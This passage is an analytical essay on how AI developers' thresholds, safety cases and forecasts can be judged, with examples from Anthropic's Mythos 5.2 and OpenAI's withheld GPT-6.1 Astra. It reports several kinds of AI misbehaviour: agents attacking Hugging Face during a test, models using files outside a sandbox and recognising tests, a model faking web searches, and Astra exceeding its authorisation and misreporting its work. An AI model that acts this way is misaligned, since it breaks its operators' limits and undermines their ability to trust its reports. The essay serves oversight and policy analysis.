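That reading is wrong, although Anthropic had not published the full draft by 23 October, according to Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*. The bill's threshold concerns expected harm, so a judge could block a model before any such harm occurred. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI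 safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that AI companies have reported no losses on that scale so far.

The phrase "only kicks in" is also wrong about the rest of the bill. The threshold applies to the power to block a model, but developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and submit to outside evaluation in any case. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), the June proposal which the company says it based the bill on, would apply those duties to developers according to their computing power, revenue and research spending, whether or not anyone had been harmed.

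Criticism of the threshold is better founded. In June, Anthropic suggested letting an agency act when an assessment found a "significant risk" of catastrophic harm, and used the word "imminent" only for emergency measures. Under the reported bill, a judge can block a model only if the risk is imminent. If courts read that strictly, the government might be unable to stop a company from publishing the weights of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon over the next two years, even though nobody could recall the weights afterwards.

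## Thresholds, safety cases and forecasts fixed before release

Knowing how a release turned out cannot change a standard written beforehand. Both legislatures and developers can write such standards. A developer can set a threshold that triggers extra safeguards, write a safety case for the release, or publish a forecast of how the model will behave. Reviewers can later compare what the developer did with what it wrote, but the developer usually chose the wording and holds most of the evidence, and reviewers have to allow for that.

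### Thresholds in safety frameworks

A threshold is a level of capability at which a developer promises to take particular precautions. For example, a developer might promise to give a model only to vetted customers once it can carry out a network attack that would take an expert a week. METR, one of the organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack, has analysed twelve published safety frameworks. According to METR's *Featured Research*, the frameworks' common elements include capability thresholds, protection of model weights and safeguards on deployment.

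To use a threshold, a reviewer needs to know what the developer will measure and how, what result crosses the threshold, and what happens if the result is uncertain. In November 2026, Anthropic and its critics disagreed about a threshold for which only the number was clear.

#### Mythos 5.2 and the factor of two

That month Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model, with a system card describing its tests and findings about risk. One threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The summary *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)* describes the threshold as compressing two years of progress into one. Research at that pace could produce dangerous capabilities before anyone has safeguards ready.

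Anthropic wrote in the card that it did not believe internal use of the model doubled the pace of its overall research progress. A few days earlier, METR had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an 11-week investigation inside the company. METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It would not have been surprised by a true acceleration of 1.3 or 3 times, according to the extracts in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

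In his review of the card, Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic could not be confident of staying under 2 when the estimates were so close to it. He cited an estimate of 1.88, in which 32 of 100 repeated calculations gave 2 or more, and concluded that the model had reached the threshold. He also complained that Anthropic had not explained what results would trigger its next thresholds for biology and cybersecurity. For AI research, he and Anthropic agreed on the threshold but disagreed about whether the model had reached it.

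Anthropic has a better defence than the closeness of 1.9 to 2 suggests. METR's figure is the total change in pace, whatever caused it, while Anthropic's statement was about the effect of using the model. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If 80% of the extra 0.9 came from AI, then AI alone raised the pace to

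1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

On this reading, the total pace would have to reach 2.25 times the old one before AI had doubled it. METR's interval includes 2.25, so Anthropic could be under the threshold but could not be sure. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the 1.9 figure also reflected a newer internal model than Mythos 5.2.

But the policy applies when Anthropic either observes or expects the acceleration. The day after the release, Anthropic updated its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The two statements can both be true, since the card's was about one model and the S-1's was about what Anthropic expected to come next. But someone who read only the card's statement could have thought the threshold was some way off.

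#### What counts as twice as fast

The choice of measure matters more than the difference between 1.9 and 2:

| Measure of acceleration at Anthropic | Figure |
|---|---|
| Staff's own estimates of their productivity with the best internal model | about 12× |
| Code merged per day, compared with 2021–2024 | 8× |
| Growth in benchmark scores, including new unreleased models | 1.9× |
| Growth in benchmark scores, as first reported without them | 1.7× |

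According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the 12× figure comes from informal polls and interviews. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's gain is not the same as the whole company's. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that the eightfold rise in code implied that individual researchers had become more than twice as productive, though some of his colleagues disagreed. Even if he is right, researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computers to finish their experiments.

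A developer should also decide beforehand how likely a crossing must be before it counts a threshold as crossed. Suppose we treat the 32 calculations out of 100 as a 32% chance that the true factor is at least 2. Anthropic would not have crossed the threshold under a rule that requires crossing to be more likely than not, but would have under a rule that counts the threshold as crossed unless the developer can rule that out.

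Anthropic had already expressed more doubt in private than in public. In its public risk report in August, it stated that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic added in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". It also thought its central estimate, just under 2, was more likely too high than too low, which partly supports the public wording. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The private version is useful evidence because Anthropic wrote it before METR's estimate came out, so hindsight could not have influenced it.

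#### Training a model to stay under the line

During training, Anthropic limited how much Mythos 5.2 improved at some skills that could speed up AI development, such as writing faster code for AI chips. It performs about as well at these skills as an earlier model, Opus 5.5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic may have done this to stay below 2.

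Making a model less dangerous to avoid crossing a threshold is usually good. Removing its ability to design a virus, for example, makes the public safer. But AI research at Anthropic speeds up because its own staff use its models, and they can use versions the public never gets. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Weakening the released version therefore does little to slow Anthropic's research, although it limits what outsiders can do with the model.

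### When the company rewrites its own policy

Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. It had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it also lacked a significant lead over competitors. Anthropic now promised regular risk reports, and a published discussion whenever a new model was significantly more capable than the models covered in the last report.

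A reviewer can check whether a company published a report more easily than whether it would have paused. But publishing a report also costs a company much less than pausing, and the report may be poor. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey response as a negative answer.

Developers need to be able to revise their thresholds, because they set them before they know much about the models. The timing of a revision often shows whether it was fair. Suppose a developer promises not to release any model that helps more than 5% of test participants complete a dangerous task. It tests a model, gets 7%, raises the limit to 10% and releases the model. The release complies with the new policy, but the developer broke its promise. If it had raised the limit months earlier, after finding that 6% of participants could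 complete the task with a search engine, the change would have been reasonable.

Reviewers should judge a release by the policy in force before the developer saw the test results, and judge any later change to that policy as a separate decision. Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under version 3.0 of its policy, so it matters how much the company knew about the model by 24 February. Developers could avoid the suspicion that they changed a policy to suit the results by applying each new version only to models they have not yet begun to train.

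### Safety cases

A threshold tells a developer when to act, but not whether its safeguards are good enough. A safety case is supposed to answer that. It consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument connecting the two. A simple invented one might run:

- *Claim*: the model cannot damage outside systems during this test.
- *Argument*: every action passes through a monitor, and the monitor blocks harmful actions.
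- *Evidence*: the logs contain no action that bypassed the monitor, and it blocked 98 of 100 planted attacks.

A critic can now ask what happened with the other two attacks, or whether a real attack would resemble the planted ones. A statement that the developer had tested the model thoroughly would be much harder to challenge. METR researchers did something similar in September 2026 for a monitor they had built. According to METR's *Notes*, they listed the claims that had to be true for the monitor to work, the evidence for each claim, and the remaining gaps.

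That month OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before training runs continue. A safety case written only for a launch would come too late for some dangers. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, when nobody was making a release decision.

The risk argument in the Mythos 5.2 card works much like a safety case. Anthropic kept the numbered claims from its earlier argument about misaligned behaviour and described how the new model affected each one. It acknowledged that the model's greater abilities, including at acting covertly, weakened some of the claims, but kept its conclusion because it thought the remaining support was still enough. Mowshowitz accepted this for now, but worried that a company that discusses only changes will dismiss each small one and keep an argument long after it stops being credible.

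Several arguments for the same conclusion are less reassuring if they share an assumption. If three independent arguments each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. But if all three depend on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that they all fail is at least 5%.

Many safety arguments assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. METR's researchers reported in November that recent models can increasingly tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because the environment looks fake.

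This makes even good results harder to interpret. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to contain the model. The model used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The newer model may be much better behaved, better at noticing a test, or both. Anthropic also relies on transcripts of internal use and on interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings. These could help distinguish between the explanations.

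### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

A developer can argue in a safety case that a model is safe, or only that its marginal risk, the danger it adds to those people already face, is small. OpenAI made the marginal-risk argument when it published the full GPT-2, and Anthropic made it when it showed that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Anthropic covered both absolute and marginal risk in its August 2026 report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

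The contribution attributed to a model depends on the baseline. The Mythos 5.2 card describes a biology exercise in which graders estimated that participants' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model. The corresponding figure for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Mythos 5.2's estimated contribution is therefore 15 days compared with having no such model, but only 6.6 days compared with Opus 5.5.

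If each company measures the risk its model adds against a baseline that includes earlier releases, a large total increase can go unnoticed. Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster is 1%, and ten companies each release a model that raises it by one percentage point. Each company can truthfully say that it added only one point to the existing risk, but the risk is now 11%. Two companies can also each justify a release by assuming that attackers will soon have the other's planned model anyway.

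The right baseline depends on the decision. A company that cannot withdraw its rivals' models should consider how much risk its own release would add. A government that can restrict every company should consider the total risk from all their models. In either case, the comparison should include only what likely attackers can get. A model available only to vetted customers doesn't belong in the baseline for a release to the general public. The existence of a hosted model also does little to justify publishing weights, because the owner can switch off a hosted model but nobody can recall published weights.

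### Forecasts and the Brier score

A developer can go further and predict what a release will do. If it states its predictions as probabilities, reviewers can check them with the Brier score. For each prediction, they take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not) and square it. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better.

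Suppose one in ten launches leads to an incident. Two forecasters would score as follows:

- 10% every time: (9 × 0.1² + 0.9²) / 10 = 0.09
- 0% every time: (9 × 0² + 1²) / 10 = 0.10

The second forecaster, who saw no risk, gets a perfect score on nine of the ten launches but still does worse overall. Anyone who scored only one launch without an incident would have preferred this forecaster, which is the same mistake as judging a decision by one result. The gap between the two forecasters' scores is small even after ten launches, so reviewers need many forecasts to tell a good forecaster from a complacent one.

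Forecasts written down beforehand also guard against false memories of having known. Mowshowitz wrote that METR's finding at Anthropic did not surprise him, and that he was surprised so many others had not expected it. He also wrote that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. Greenblatt's forecast now looks too low, but it can be checked. It is also evidence that a well-informed person could have underestimated the acceleration without being careless.

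#### Simulating a launch with old conversations

OpenAI has tried to forecast how often its models will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with an existing model and removed information that could identify the users. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader counted how often the replies fell into categories of misbehaviour, such as producing banned sexual content or deceiving the user about using a tool. The share of bad replies became the forecast for the new model. After release, the researchers ran the same grader on real conversations and compared the results with the forecast.

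The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions for 20 categories before looking at the real rates. But they had updated their method after OpenAI released the model, so these were blind predictions rather than true forecasts. They tested the method on earlier models retrospectively.

When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. In categories where comparison was possible, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual test on difficult prompts. Most of the method's predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

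Williams and colleagues also compared their method with a simpler one, which assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the last. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories but not on average, so it failed the first test they had set themselves. GPT-5.4 behaved much like its predecessor in many categories, which made the simpler method hard to beat. Of the 11 categories that did change substantially, the simulation came closer in 8. Accuracy in those categories is more useful to a developer, since launches tend to go wrong when a new model does something the old one didn't.

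The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimated that with a perfect copy of the environment, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

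The Brier score barely changes with a 21-fold error in forecasting something so rare. If the true rate is 35.2 per 100,000, forecasting 1.7 makes the expected score only 0.03% worse than forecasting the true rate. Williams and colleagues used a logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The same error makes the expected logarithmic score about 23% worse. A developer should choose the scoring rule before the results come in, and a logarithmic one is better for rare harms.

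Some harms are too rare for any scoring rule to help. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would probably not include it, and a developer would need to simulate about 30 million to have a 95% chance of including it. Developers also can't learn from old conversations what users will do with abilities that earlier models lacked. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations, correcting for the oversampling afterwards, and running other tests designed to provoke rare failures.

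Outsiders can repeat a rougher version of the study. Williams and colleagues ran their method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 on OpenAI's recent data. It picked the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time, which is better than chance but not good enough to decide a launch.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, a release that never happened

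In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain also described a trade-off with laziness. A model that stops at every obstacle rarely exceeds its authority but finishes little work. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

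Because OpenAI withheld the model, there is no public outcome, and reviewers can judge the decision only by what OpenAI knew and the standards it had set.

OpenAI's safety framework had thresholds, but they covered dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI said it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour. After the GPT-4o update in 2025, the company had also promised to let behaviour problems block a launch, without specifying how bad they had to be. Withholding Astra is consistent with that promise. Jain called the company's bar "extremely high" but gave no figure for the bar or for the model.

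A usable threshold would have needed two numbers, because a model could meet a limit on exceeding its authority by doing almost nothing. OpenAI could have said, for example, that a model may exceed its authority in at most one task in 10,000 and give up on at most 5% of the tasks it could finish.

A safety case would have required OpenAI to explain why the remaining failures were acceptable, or why no safeguard could make them acceptable. The answer might differ between a chatbot and an agent that can delete files. It might also have supported a restricted release to customers whose systems the model could not damage. Outsiders can't tell from Jain's statement whether OpenAI considered such a release.

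OpenAI could also have forecast how often GPT-6.1 Astra would exceed its authority. Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their actions depend on files and services outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues made progress on this with about 120,000 records of OpenAI staff using the company's coding tool. They had another model imitate the outside services and gave that model material such as a copy of the code the staff had been working on. An AI judge shown a real and a simulated continuation picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the extra material, the judge picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time.

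Reviewers could not have scored a forecast of how GPT-6.1 Astra would behave in public, however, because OpenAI never released it. If a developer releases only the models it considers safe, almost all the forecasts that reviewers can score will be low-risk ones. Its high-risk forecasts might be far too pessimistic without anyone knowing. The developer could partly fix this by forecasting things that will happen whether or not it releases the model, such as what outside testers will find or how the model will behave when its own staff use it.

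For now, outsiders can verify little more than that OpenAI held the model back. The decision probably cost OpenAI sales, which is some evidence that its concern was genuine. But OpenAI announced the decision the day before executives from several AI companies were due to meet President Trump, when a reputation for caution may have been useful. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, which was an independent reason to worry about models that exceed their authority. That makes the decision look reasonable, but outsiders can't confirm that the model fell short unless OpenAI publishes its test results and the threshold it applied.

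### What written standards miss

A developer can satisfy its framework on paper while a safeguard isn't working. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A reviewer who read only Anthropic's policies during those months would have had no reason to suspect a problem, but sending the system a few forbidden requests every week might have exposed it. A framework should therefore require developers to have each safeguard, test it regularly in operation, and record dated results.

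Developers also can't set a threshold for a danger nobody has thought of. OpenAI had no category for calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 started doing it. Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of simulated conversations would have revealed it before release, although they already knew it existed and it was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, they set a standard for unknown problems in advance by predicting that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear in more than about 3 in 100,000 conversations, and they found none that did. A developer can similarly commit to how thoroughly it will search for unexpected problems and who can stop a launch if it finds one. If something unforeseen then goes wrong, reviewers can check whether the developer kept those commitments.

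A harder problem is that the company being judged holds the evidence. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages on Anthropic, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the details would reveal commercial secrets and help other companies go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The second reason is serious, because the report was about the danger of going too fast, but a company could also use it to justify hiding embarrassing evidence.

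METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on them, so readers know how much they have to take on trust. METR takes no payment for such work, but it depends on companies for access, which gives it a reason not to offend them. It still published a conclusion less reassuring than Anthropic's public statement in August. A reviewer would be easier to trust if the company could not withdraw its access and if it could show the redacted evidence to a regulator.

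Finally, a company can follow a sound process in pursuit of a bad goal. Anthropic's threshold for AI research sets the point at which faster progress calls for stronger precautions, but it doesn't cover whether the company should be doubling the pace of AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down while METR was still measuring how much the company had sped up. A safety case might show convincingly that a model has less than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, but no test of the model can show that 1% is acceptable. The people who would bear that risk can fairly object before the release, even if the developer has followed every rule it set itself.
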